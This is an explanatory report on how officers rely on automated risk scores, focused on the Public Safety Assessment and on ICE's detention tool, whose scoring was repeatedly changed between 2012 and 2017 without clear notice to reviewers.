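# Automated risk scores and the officers who rely on them without knowing how they work

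## What a risk score is and what the reviewing officer is meant to add

A risk score is a number or level (low, medium, high) that a tool assigns to a person to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date or a new offence. Governments use these tools where officials must decide about many people with little time for each. Judges see scores before they set bail, child-protection workers see them before they choose which families to investigate, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool of this kind to recommend whether to detain or release people facing deportation. The tool usually has no formal power to decide. An official, called the officer in this report, sees the score, makes or proposes the decision, and signs it. A supervisor may review and reverse that decision.

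Many of the tools use only arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper. A well-documented example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again while awaiting trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, reports that dozens of US jurisdictions give the assessment to judges.

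### From facts to a recommendation

A points-based tool works in four steps, and the PSA shows all of them.

Someone first enters facts about the person. The PSA uses nine: the person's age and eight items about the current charge and criminal record. It does not use race, gender, employment or housing.

The tool then adds points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes guidance on the PSA, lists all the point values in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For the risk of missing court, a pending charge adds 1 point and any earlier conviction adds 1. One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2, two or more add 4, and an older missed hearing adds 1. The total runs from 0 to 7.

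Thresholds turn the total into a level. The PSA converts those 0 to 7 points to a scale from 1 to 6, on which 3 and 4 points both give level 4, and 5 and 6 both give level 5, so an extra point does not always raise a person's level. *What Is Risk Assessment*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, acknowledges that agencies have little empirical guidance on where to set cutoffs. It advises them to consider local resources, since a scheme that labels far more people high-risk than staff can manage is of little use. On that reasoning, the same person could be rated "high" in a well-staffed county and "medium" in a poorly staffed one.

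Last, a table attaches an action to each level or combination of levels. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the table used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The recommendation was a signature bond (release on a signed promise, with no cash up front) for a person who scored below 5 for both missing court and new criminal activity. It was cash bail for anyone who scored 5 or 6 on either scale, and for anyone with a serious violent charge, an extradition or a warning flag for violence, whatever their scores.

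The PSA's scores work the same way everywhere, but this last step is local. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, reproduces New Jersey's table, a grid coloured from green to red. It notes that courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the entries together. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells local teams to decide everything about the grid, from the shading to the release level in each box, and to revise it as results come in or resources change. Dane County's grid has since taken a different form.

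However accurate the first three steps are, the fourth still requires a choice. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. As Imai and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether bail or detention would change that outcome for the person concerned, or whether the change would outweigh the drawbacks. Value judgements also enter earlier. When Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a better scoring rule for the PSA's violence flag, the answer depended on how much weight they gave to a new violent offence. Using the same data, they could safely classify more arrestees as lower risk when the weight was low, but their method fell back on the existing rule when it was high.

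A tool's configuration, which an agency can alter, consists of the factors it counts, their points, the thresholds between risk levels and the action attached to each level. Suppose a tool gives 2 points for a pending charge, 2 for a missed hearing and 1 for having no job. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk and leads to release, 4 to 6 is medium and leads to release with weekly reporting, and 7 or more is high and leads to detention. A man who rents his room by the month has a pending charge, one missed hearing and no job. His total is 5, so the tool rates him medium risk.

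| What the agency alters | Points | Level | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Medium | Release with reporting |
| Adds a factor: renting by the month, 2 points | 7 | High | Detain |
| Raises a missed hearing from 2 points to 4 | 7 | High | Detain |
| Starts "high" at 5 points instead of 7 | 5 | High | Detain |
| Attaches "detain" to the medium level | 5 | Medium | Detain |

The man is the same in every row, and the officer's screen always has the same two boxes, one for the level and one for the recommendation. An attentive officer might notice "medium" beside "detain", because medium used to go with release. The screen gives no such clue when the change is a new factor, a heavier weight or a lower threshold, because it then shows "high" beside "detain", as the officer has always seen.

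Real screens vary in how much they show. The PSA printout shows a lot. Imai and colleagues list the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the criminal record behind those inputs, and the recommendation. They do not list the points, the thresholds or the local grid, though APPR publishes the points and thresholds, and a judge can look them up.

### Four things an officer may not know

An officer may not know which facts the tool counts. The officer may then add weight for a missed hearing that the tool has already counted, or wrongly assume that the score reflects the gravity of the charge. APPR warns that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA.

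An officer can know which facts a score uses without knowing how much each one counts. On the PSA's scale for new arrests, a pending charge adds 3 points and a past felony conviction adds 1, a ratio few people would guess. A reviewer who knows the weights can also see where to look for mistakes, because a dismissed charge still recorded as pending can raise the result by two of the six levels.

An officer who knows exactly how the points are assigned still may not know how often the tool is wrong. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, 60% of people with a score of 6 reoffended and 40% did not. An officer who sees only "high" cannot tell whether the reoffending rate is 60% or 20%, and sometimes the agency cannot either. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time, but APPR cautions that a jurisdiction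 new to the tool will not know its own rates until it has used the tool and analysed the results.

Not knowing a tool's error rate can shift people's judgement without their noticing. *The Effect of Informing Participants* compared people who knew the false-alarm rate of an automated mine detector with people who did not, as both groups used it to look for mines. When the detector gave many false alarms, the uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common. The informed participants' willingness barely changed. Looking for mines is very different from deciding about detention, so the result is better evidence that knowing the error rate matters than of how officers behave.

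Finally, an officer may not know that the tool has changed. An officer who has never seen the points can still learn, from hundreds of cases, when the recommendations tend to be sound and when they need a second look. This knowledge partly makes up for the missing documentation, but after an unannounced change it misleads the officer. The officer also has less reason to investigate, because the tool still feels familiar.

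*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which online workers played a 150-round game with an automated assistant that labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept a label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay to work out the answer, which in effect left them with nothing for that round. They could make money only by learning which objects the assistant got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better when the new version made no new kinds of error. But when it erred on objects they had learned to trust it with, they did worse than they would have done with the old version, because they had to learn its mistakes afresh.

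Bansal and colleagues also defined a way to measure the problem. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version gets right too:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

After a simple model for predicting reoffending was retrained on more data, its performance on a standard measure rose from 0.68 to 0.72. But the retrained model made errors on 28% of the cases that the original had got right.

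It is uncertain how far this applies to officers. The researchers designed the game so that nobody could have expertise in the task, whereas an experienced officer may find a recommendation odd on the facts alone. On the other hand, the workers learned after every round whether they had been right. Officers rarely find out, and an unnecessary detention produces no visible error because a detained person cannot miss a hearing. When a tool changes, an officer would therefore have to relearn it with much poorer feedback than the workers had.

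Bansal and colleagues studied changes in accuracy on tasks with a right answer, not changes in policy. If an agency attaches the recommendation "detain" to the medium risk level, it has changed its policy, and counting errors will not reveal this change. Whether officers miss such changes depends in each case on what notices, manuals and screens told them.

### What agencies say the officer adds

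Official policies give the human a large role. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, which none of the seven defines precisely. The underlying expectation is that the officer will bring in facts the tool lacks, correct its errors, and answer for the decision.

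Of the things an officer is meant to add, facts missing from the score are the easiest to defend. APPR wants judges to consider the nature of the charges, what the prosecution, the defence and any victims say, and the person's job, family and housing. It calls the entries in its grid "presumptive", a starting point for someone about whom the judge knows nothing else. In Dane County, judges were required by law to weigh ties to the community. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a report on a field trial there, notes that the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

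For this to work, the reviewing officer must have further facts and know which ones the tool has already used, and neither is guaranteed. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues ran, judges made the first decision on paper, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They had the charges, an affidavit of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer), the results of any online record search they chose to run and, in half the design, the PSA. The information such a judge could add therefore came largely from the police.

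Agencies also have a reason to discourage officers from adding to the score, because they adopt scores partly to make decisions consistent. APPR advises jurisdictions to limit when they allow exceptions, so that exceptions don't overshadow the rule. An officer can reasonably read that as an instruction to depart from the recommendation only rarely.

To correct errors, the officer needs more: access to the inputs, some idea of how the tool normally behaves, time to compare the two, and the power to override the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, adopts a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a means to intervene, relevant information, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. It says training should cover the system's limits and examples of its failures. Surprisingly, its list of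 training items omits notice of later changes, even though a change to the system can immediately make lessons about an old version's failures out of date.

Green doubts that better conditions would be enough. He reads the research as showing that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so their overrides often make decisions worse. He argues that if a tool leaves out something essential, the agency should fix the tool or stop using it. His argument is stronger against relying on officers to spot faulty predictions than against letting them make clerical corrections, such as removing a charge that a court has dismissed.

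The remaining purpose of review is to have a person answer for the result. APPR states that the final decision "always lies with the judge". When an officer signs a decision, the affected person has someone to question and a supervisor has someone to hold to account. But to answer for a decision, an officer needs both the authority to have decided otherwise and a fair idea of the policy behind the recommendation. Green argues that without these, oversight shifts blame from the agency leaders who chose the system to front-line staff who had little control over it. The EDPS likewise warns against using operators as scapegoats. The problem is worse when someone changes the system's configuration without telling the officer, who then signs decisions without knowing that the policy behind them has changed.

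### Automation bias and the rubber stamp

Two terms describe review that fails, and they are easy to run together.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the officer acts on bad advice. For example, the screen shows "detain" and the officer detains a man, although a letter in the file proves that he missed his hearing because he was in hospital. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, and overlooks a threat described in the police report.

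*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work that found automation bias in experienced users too and linked it to heavy mental load. The harder a machine is to check, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Accuracy can worsen the bias, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

A rubber stamp is a review that approves the tool's output without any check that could change the result. The term describes the procedure, so even an officer who does not trust the tool too much is rubber-stamping if the agency allows two minutes a case or forbids overrides. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a human formally decides but the system's recommendation largely determines the outcome.

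The difference between automation bias and rubber-stamping matters once a configuration has changed. If the threshold has been lowered without notice, an officer who approves "detain" may show no automation bias, because nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation. But the review can still be a rubber stamp of the new policy if the officer checks the recommendation only against a memory of how the old version behaved.

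## How ICE's detention tool was changed between 2012 and 2017

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) is the best-documented case of an agency reconfiguring a tool while its officers kept using it. Between 2012 and 2015, under Democratic President Obama, the agency changed the factors, their points, the thresholds and the action attached to each risk level. In 2017, under Republican President Trump, it removed one of the possible actions.

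The tool's scoring rules are public because of a lawsuit. Evans and Koulish (2020) describe in *Manipulating Risk* how they and three colleagues requested the rules in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. The group sued, and signed a settlement with DHS the day before Trump took office in January 2017. DHS released more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material, which Evans and Koulish have put online with a spreadsheet of the point values.

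Evans and Koulish both want immigration detention abolished, which is a reason to treat their conclusions with some caution, but anyone can check the points and thresholds against the department's own spreadsheet. It lists 19 versions of the tool, including some from the pilot. Evans and Koulish group these into three main versions, dating from 2012, January 2014 and February 2015.

### The four modules

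ICE tried the RCA in its Baltimore and Washington offices from July 2012 and extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officers had to complete it for nearly every adult in ICE custody, 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) count more than 100 factors in the tool, divided into four modules.

In the first module, the officer looks for special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child, or a history of torture or trafficking. Under the 2012 rules, the tool did not recommend detention for a vulnerable person unless the law required it or the person had returned after an earlier deportation. Release was still not guaranteed, because the tool left the decision to a supervisor unless both risk levels were low. About six months after the tool's first launch in July 2012, ICE was detaining 63% of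 the vulnerable people whom the law did not require it to detain.

The second module deals with mandatory detention. US law requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain convictions, and allows it to release others. The module sorts people into these two groups automatically, using the immigration charges officers entered. Evans and Koulish found what looks like a coding mistake. The module treated violating a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. They think the mistake may have affected thousands of people.

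The third module measures the risk to public safety, mostly from criminal records. In 2012 it gave the charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE 2 points if it was of low severity, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if in the highest class. It then added points for the person's most serious other conviction, with fewer for older ones. A low-severity conviction, for example, was worth 2 points for five years, 1 for the next five and nothing after that. It also added points for any remaining convictions, repeated violent charges, open warrants for violent crimes, escapes and suspected gang membership. A total of 0 to 4 was low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

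A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence was worth 7 points even without a conviction, as many as a charge of intentional homicide, although ICE's own list put drunk driving and domestic violence in the low-severity class. When the same tool recommended how secure a detainee's housing should be, it scored these two offences by their ordinary severity. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the 7 points overstated the danger. That doesn't quite follow, because a drunk driver can be dangerous on the road without being dangerous in detention.

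Officers had little discretion to score a person more leniently. In one training case, the officer believes that a man with gang tattoos has distanced himself from the gang since his teens and now focuses on supporting his siblings. Under the manual, the officer must still score him as a member, with the same points as someone who says he is active in a gang.

The fourth module measures flight risk, mostly from facts the officer gathers by interview. Ties to the community reduce the score. In 2012 a US citizen spouse or child took off 2 points, and living with close family, six months at one address, owning property, a work permit and a lawyer took off 1 each. No stable address added 2 points, and a past breach of bond added 1. Only a total of −5 or lower counted as low risk, so a person needed several ties to get that rating. Totals from −4 to 1 were medium, and 2 or more was high.

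### From the scores to a decision

The tool combined the two risk levels, together with the results of the first two modules, to give one of four results:

- **Detain without bond.** ICE holds the person and sets no sum that would secure release.
- **Detain, eligible for bond.** The person can leave after paying a sum that ICE sets.
- **Supervisor to determine.** The tool makes no recommendation.
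- **Release.** The person leaves under some level of ICE supervision, without paying.

Where the tool recommended bond, it also calculated the amount. With $P$ for the public safety points and $F$ for the flight risk points, the bond in dollars was:

$$B = 1000 \times (P + F)$$

Someone with 12 points for public safety and −3 for flight would therefore get a recommended bond of $9,000. ICE told its offices that the formula did not replace local practice and that supervisors could override it.

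The officer who ran the tool stated whether they agreed with its recommendation and explained any disagreement. A supervisor then read the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision. Supervisors who overrode the tool had to justify the decision in writing. When the tool returned "Supervisor to determine," they did not have to write a justification, because the tool had made no recommendation.

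DHS acknowledged that the RCA left out facts that should affect detention decisions. The tool did not count threats to national security, the length of a person's lawful residence, arrival as a child, conditions in the home country, or a nationality that made removal unlikely. Supervisors could therefore contribute in the way official policies on human oversight usually describe, by considering these facts and overriding the tool's recommendation in either direction when the facts supported it.

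### How supervisors treated the first version

ICE compared recommendations with final decisions within about a month of the national rollout, when officers were completing the RCA for 83% of the people they took into custody. Evans and Koulish reproduce the figures:

| | Tool's recommendation | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain with bond | 33% | 15% |
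| Supervisor to determine | 20% | Not applicable |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |

Supervisors often overruled the tool. Out of every 100 people, the tool recommended bond for 33 and supervisors granted it to 15, so they must have rejected at least 18 of those recommendations. This is consistent with the 25% override rate ICE recorded in February 2013.

From the beginning, release depended far more on supervisors than on the tool. Even if supervisors accepted every release recommendation, those cases made up only about one in twelve of the people they released. The rest were released after the tool had recommended detention or made no recommendation.

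Supervisors mostly used this freedom to be stricter, however. The two leading causes of overrides suggest different kinds of review. The first was expedited removal, a procedure in which an immigration officer can order a person's removal without a hearing. The tool recommended bond in these cases, and supervisors changed the result to detention without bond. Evans and Koulish class expedited removal as mandatory detention, so the supervisors appear to have corrected a flaw in the tool's design. By August 2013 DHS had reprogrammed the tool to recommend detention without bond in every such case.

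Drunk driving was the second cause of overrides. In roughly 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors replaced a bond recommendation with detention without bond, often because of local policy. Some field offices automatically detained anyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A supervisor applying such a rule would repeatedly override the tool without knowing how it had scored the case or looking more closely at the person. A high override rate can therefore result from a fixed local rule rather than careful review.

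### January 2014: fitting the tool to its reviewers

After finding that supervisors overrode a quarter of the tool's recommendations, ICE changed the tool to agree with them more often, rather than examine whether the tool or the supervisors had judged the risk better. In a January 2014 memo to field offices, headquarters explained that new scoring would match the tool more closely to ICE's priorities and to the decisions its staff were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

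ICE made two changes to the public safety module. It lowered the top of the low-risk band from 4 points to 3, and it moved most drug possession offences from low to moderate severity, which raised a recent conviction from 2 points to 4. Someone whose only record was one recent possession conviction would have stayed at low risk under either change alone, with 4 points under the old threshold or 2 points under the new one. Together, the changes made that person a medium risk and ruled out a release recommendation. An officer who knew about only one of the changes could not have worked out the result.

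The high-risk band also widened, starting at 9 points instead of 12. Other changes in the 2014 version were more lenient. ICE reduced the severity of petty theft and illegal re-entry, and it cut the points for suspected gang membership from 7 to 5. In the flight risk module, it deducted 3 points for several ties that had previously lowered the score by 1 or 2, and it relaxed the threshold for low risk from −5 to −2. The tool now recommended release for people with low public safety risk and medium flight risk, whose cases it had previously left to the supervisor. The memo's aim was to recommend detention more often for people with criminal records and release more often for people with ties and no record, which was how supervisors were already inclined to decide.

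Supervisors' decisions could have shown the designers where the tool was going wrong, because supervisors saw facts that the tool left out, and in the expedited removal cases they had been right. But the designers also needed evidence of what happened to people after release. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice and weight of the factors, and for the evidence behind later changes, and received neither. The documents they did receive give supervisors' decisions as the reason for the new scores and contain no sign that people the tool had rated low-risk went on to commit crimes.

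That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because DHS certified that it had handed over every document in three categories, such as guidance to supervisors on overrides, and validation studies were not among them. ICE claimed in its training guide that the method followed "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but none of the released documents explains what that standard was.

Changing the tool to match past decisions also makes agreement between supervisor and tool much less informative. Suppose a supervisor always detained people with a recent drug possession conviction. In 2013 this meant overriding a release recommendation, at least for people with low flight risk, and writing down a reason. In 2014 the tool returned "supervisor to determine" for the same people, so the same decision no longer needed a justification or appeared in the statistics as an override.

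This matters for any later figure on overrides. The DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, covered the RCA in a February 2015 report on alternatives to detention (OIG-15-22), which Koulish and Evans cite for data on the four recommendations. A reported fall in the override rate, from about 22% to 7.6%, remains unconfirmed. Even if the figures are right, the rate could have fallen that far without supervisors deciding any case differently.

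### February 2015: enforcement priorities take over

In 2014 President Obama announced a three-tier policy on whom immigration officers should pursue first, and in the next major revision, in February 2015, ICE rebuilt the RCA around it. A staff guide listed the recommendation that each new priority would normally produce. Suspected gang members, for example, would get "detain", and people outside all the priority groups would get "release".

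The scoring of flight risk changed most. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, when 9 were enough for a high rating. Abuse of a visa added 7 points, as did a removal order from before 2014 if the government had already deported the person once. ICE stopped counting most of the older signs of risk, including previous attempts to avoid removal. It also gave less weight to many ties to the community. Having a lawyer or a work permit no longer lowered the score, and each tie that still counted lowered it by 1 point.

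The tool could produce odd scores, such as giving 14 points to a woman who had crossed the border in February 2014 and attended every hearing since, but none to a man for having once breached an immigration bond. It had already been measuring ties directly, so it did not need the date of entry to account for the fewer ties that recent arrivals may well have. Evans and Koulish cite court data showing that most people in removal proceedings attend their hearings, and they argue that the date of entry measures enforcement policy rather than flight risk. ICE's guide supports their reading, since it describes the revision as a way of applying the agency's priorities.

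The Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent flight or danger to the community. In a constitutional analysis they describe as preliminary, Evans and Koulish argue that a "high flight risk" rating based on the date of entry doesn't establish that a person is likely to flee or is dangerous.

In the public safety module, ICE cut the score for ordinary traffic offences to zero, which corrected an obvious excess. It also gave weapons offences and drug distribution the same 7 points as drunk driving, and raised suspected gang membership from 5 points to 9, enough to classify a person with no criminal record as high-risk.

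Finally, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. The table below, compiled from Evans and Koulish's reconstruction, gives the result for every combination of risk levels. It applies to people who had no removal order and were not subject to mandatory detention. "Bond" means detention with the option of paying for release, "detain" means detention without bond, and "supervisor" means the tool made no recommendation.

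| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
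| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

In 2012, none of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. Two did in 2014, and five did in 2015. The number that led to release rose from one to two, then fell back to one. These are counts of rules and don't measure how many people fell into each combination.

The 2015 revision removed the tool's bond recommendation, which affected even people whom the law allowed ICE to release. If the supervisor accepted "detain", the person had to ask an immigration judge for bond, which could take weeks. The supervisor could still set a bond, but only by overriding the tool and explaining why, whereas in 2012 the supervisor had to explain refusing bond to the same person.

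### 2017: no more release recommendations

In the last documented change, in 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, including people with low risk on both scales. The scoring rules that DHS released cover only the earlier versions, so Evans and Koulish rely on a 2018 Reuters investigation, which reported that the department had eliminated the recommendation. Koulish and Evans, who analysed several sets of RCA results, write that ICE "suspended" it, which could mean that it might return.

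Only two of the RCA's four original results remained, "detain without bond" and "supervisor to determine". The tool could still rate a person as low risk, but it could no longer recommend release. A person could be released only if a supervisor chose it or an immigration judge ordered it.

In 2014 and 2015 ICE changed how the tool sorted people, and some of them benefited. In 2017 it removed the release recommendation regardless of the facts of the case, so correcting someone's record could no longer lead to one. If an officer found that a conviction belonged to another man, deleted it and ran the tool again, the tool would at best make no recommendation.

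### One man under four versions

Suppose police charge a man with driving without a licence, and ICE then takes him into custody. He has one earlier conviction, from three years ago, for the same offence. He owns his house and has lived there for years with his wife and their US-citizen daughter. He came to the country before 2014 and has no removal order or special vulnerability.

Under the 2012 rules, he gets 2 points for the new charge and 2 for the conviction, a total of 4 for public safety. For flight risk he gets −1 for living with his family, −1 for his long stay at one address, −1 for the house and −2 for his daughter's citizenship. That makes −5, which is just low enough to count as low risk. The later versions give different results:

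| Version | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4, low | −5, low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4, medium | −12, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0, low | −4, low | Release |
| 2017, if the 2015 points still applied | 0, low | −4, low | Release no longer possible |

In January 2014 his public safety score is the same as before, but the threshold is now below it. His flight score improves from −5 to −12, but this has no effect because he was already in the lowest band. In 2015 the tool stops counting the traffic offences and again recommends release. In 2017 it no longer recommends release, although he is at low risk on both scales.

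The first two rows depend on whether one of the traffic offences is the charge that brought the person to ICE. Evans and Koulish write that two traffic offences within five years were enough for a medium rating in 2014, but by their own scoring tables this holds only if one of the two is that charge. If both are older convictions, the first is worth 2 points and the second counts as a remaining misdemeanour worth 1. The total of 3 is low in every version. For someone with the same two offences on record, whether the tool could recommend release in 2014 might therefore depend on which event led to the arrest.

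The 2015 version also gave heavy weight to the date of entry. If the man had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, he would have received 14 points, less 4 for his ties. His flight score would have been 10, which is high, and the tool would have left the decision to the supervisor instead of recommending release. No recent entrant could get a release recommendation through family, property or schooling, because the tool subtracted at most 6 points for such ties, and the resulting 8 was still a medium risk, for which it also returned "supervisor to determine".

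### The tool in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Koulish and Evans still described the RCA as ICE's guide to detention decisions, and their findings on its results go up to 2019. In July 2025, ICE adopted a policy of denying bond hearings to people who had entered the country without inspection. It is unclear whether officers still use the RCA under that policy and, if so, with which settings.

If they do, the risk scores may have little effect on whether ICE detains the people the policy covers. The expedited removal cases offer a precedent. After ICE reprogrammed the tool in 2013 to recommend detention in all of them, officers no longer had to complete the full assessment, but they could still run it to decide how secure a person's detention should be.

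## What officers, judges and detainees could see of the changes

ICE headquarters told field staff about the 2014 and 2015 changes. On 6 January 2014 its assistant director for law enforcement systems and analysis had an e-mail about the new scoring sent to field office directors, and the new versions took effect between 11 and 13 January. He did the same on 11 February 2015, and ICE also issued a guide to the new scores that month. Evans and Koulish obtained both e-mails and the guide.

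It is less clear what individual officers learned. The e-mails went to directors, and it is unknown how many officers read them. The 2014 e-mail gave the reasons for the change and some of the new recommendations. But Evans and Koulish take the point values from DHS's internal spreadsheet, which field staff may never have had.

Everyone in DHS who used the tool took an online course. ICE added reference guides, a list of frequently asked questions and a "playbook" of worked cases. Some of this material covered scoring, though not always reliably. In 2012 the tool added points for flight risk if a person had previously left the country voluntarily instead of under a removal order. According to a March 2013 guide, two such departures were enough for the higher score of 5 points, but the spreadsheet still required three. Either the guide was wrong or the spreadsheet was out of date. A score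 of 5 points was enough by itself to make someone with few ties a high flight risk. The tool also scored "dropped" charges but not "dismissed" ones, and Evans and Koulish found no explanation for this in the documents.

### What the supervisor's screen showed

The supervisor worked from a summary page that listed the person's name, age, country of birth, citizenship and case status. It also gave the result of each module: any special vulnerability, whether the law required detention, the two risk levels, and the recommendation. Icons flagged a criminal record or a final removal order. Supervisors could open the individual factors behind the result but did not have to, and they had to write an explanation only if they disagreed. This description comes from 2012 training material, and ICE may have changed the page later.

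Evans and Koulish argue that supervisors who relied on this page saw "enforcement goals masquerading as risk". From February 2015, the page could show a high flight risk merely because of a person's date of entry, which ICE had added as a factor to match its enforcement priorities. A supervisor would naturally take that as a prediction that the person would disappear.

They are right about the label, but they have less evidence of what supervisors believed. ICE had told its staff from the start that the tool served its enforcement priorities, both in the frequently asked questions and in a document for all removal staff at the national rollout. A careful reader of the February 2015 guide could see that policy was driving the results. But Koulish's *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* quotes a 2012 reference guide in which ICE gave the goal as "optimizing public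 safety", so officers had received two explanations of the tool's purpose. The argument also rests on documents, not on interviews with supervisors.

### Knowing about a change and still misreading the score

Even a supervisor who had read every notice could misjudge what "high flight risk" meant in a particular case. Take a woman who entered without authorisation in March 2014, lives with her husband at an address they have had for a year, and owns some property there. Under the 2015 rules she gets 14 points for her date of entry and loses 3 for her ties. Her total of 11 makes her a high flight risk. Without the points for the date, she would score −3, which is low.

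The arrival date moved the detainee from the lowest risk level to the highest. To see this, the supervisor would need to know how many points the date adds, where the high band begins and how little the ties count. Someone who remembers only that recent arrivals now score higher might think the date had just pushed a borderline case into a higher level.

A "low" rating could mislead in the opposite direction. In 2013 the tool added a point if a detainee had previously tried to avoid removal, though enough ties could still bring the total down to low. From 2015 it no longer added that point. A supervisor trained under the old rules might assume that a low rating already accounted for such a history and not check for it. Opening the individual factors might not help if the page showed only those the tool still used.

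The notices announced the new rules only once, and the screen kept showing the old words. To read a score correctly in 2016, a supervisor had to remember a guide from February 2015 and follow it instead of the ordinary meaning of "flight risk". Some probably did, particularly in offices that handled many recent arrivals and would have seen the same rating repeatedly, but no one has measured how many.

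### Whether officers knew about the 2017 change

It is unknown whether officers knew that the release recommendation had been removed in 2017. The scoring records that DHS released stop before the change. The June 2018 press reports that brought it to public attention mention no memo, training update or on-screen message to staff, but ICE may still have sent one.

The idea that officers were unaware of the change appears in early coverage as a guess. Bonnington wrote in *ICE altered its risk assessment software to put all immigrants in detention* that ICE employees possibly "had no idea" about it, and she hoped they would override the tool more often once they knew. She offered no evidence from inside the agency.

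There is reason to doubt her guess. DHS said the change brought ICE's procedures into line with a public executive order that President Trump had signed early in 2017. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* notes that the order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting people go while their cases were pending. This was a prominent change in national policy, so officers probably expected more detention. But they could have known about the policy and still believed that the tool measured risk independently of it.

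The missing recommendation would also have been hard to notice if it was still as rare as in the tool's early days. Koulish, citing the Inspector General's figures, reports that the tool recommended release for 1,558 of 228,095 people between July 2012 and December 2013, or about one in 146. At that rate, an officer who completed ten assessments a week would have gone more than three months, on average, between release recommendations. They may have been more common by 2017, because ICE had since changed the scoring twice and the 2015 guide gave "release" as the usual result for people outside the priority groups.

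By then, ICE had also lost the office that oversaw the assessment process. The office disbanded in January 2017 and ICE did not give its duties to another, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a news report on a later audit by the DHS Inspector General. This makes a missing or incomplete notice more plausible but doesn't prove one, since the unit that had sent the notices in 2014 and 2015 still existed in 2024.

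ICE told officers to use a federal definition of violent crime when they classified open warrants, and a warrant for a violent crime added 5 points. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down part of that definition as too vague. Evans and Koulish also could not tell whether ICE had given its officers new instructions after the ruling.

### What outsiders could work out

People outside the agency knew far less than the officers did, and learned it years later. After each decision, the officer printed a summary of the assessment for the person's immigration file. Evans and Koulish write that ICE kept the results from detainees, the lawyers who challenge its detention decisions and the immigration judges who review them.

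The secrecy mattered because a judge reviews a detention only if the detained person asks for a hearing. Evans and Koulish cite a study in which only 14% of detained people had a lawyer, compared with 66% of those not detained. A man whom ICE's own tool had rated low on both scales could have used that rating to argue for release. Without it, he had to prove in other ways that he would turn up for his hearings. The secrecy also meant that DHS's lawyers did not have to defend the scoring.

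Showing a judge the rating alone may occasionally have helped a detainee. But a judge who saw "high flight risk" with no explanation might have given it real weight, even when it reflected little more than a date of entry. A judge would also have needed the scoring rules to use a rating fairly.

Researchers first worked from the printed summaries. Koulish analysed 592 assessments from ICE's Baltimore office, made in spring 2013 and obtained through records requests. The tool had rated 59.1% of the people a high flight risk and only 4.9% a low one. Each summary gave the risk levels and the recommendation but not the method behind them, so he could see that low ratings were rare but not how many ties a person needed to get one. By the time his article appeared in 2017, ICE had twice replaced the scoring it described.

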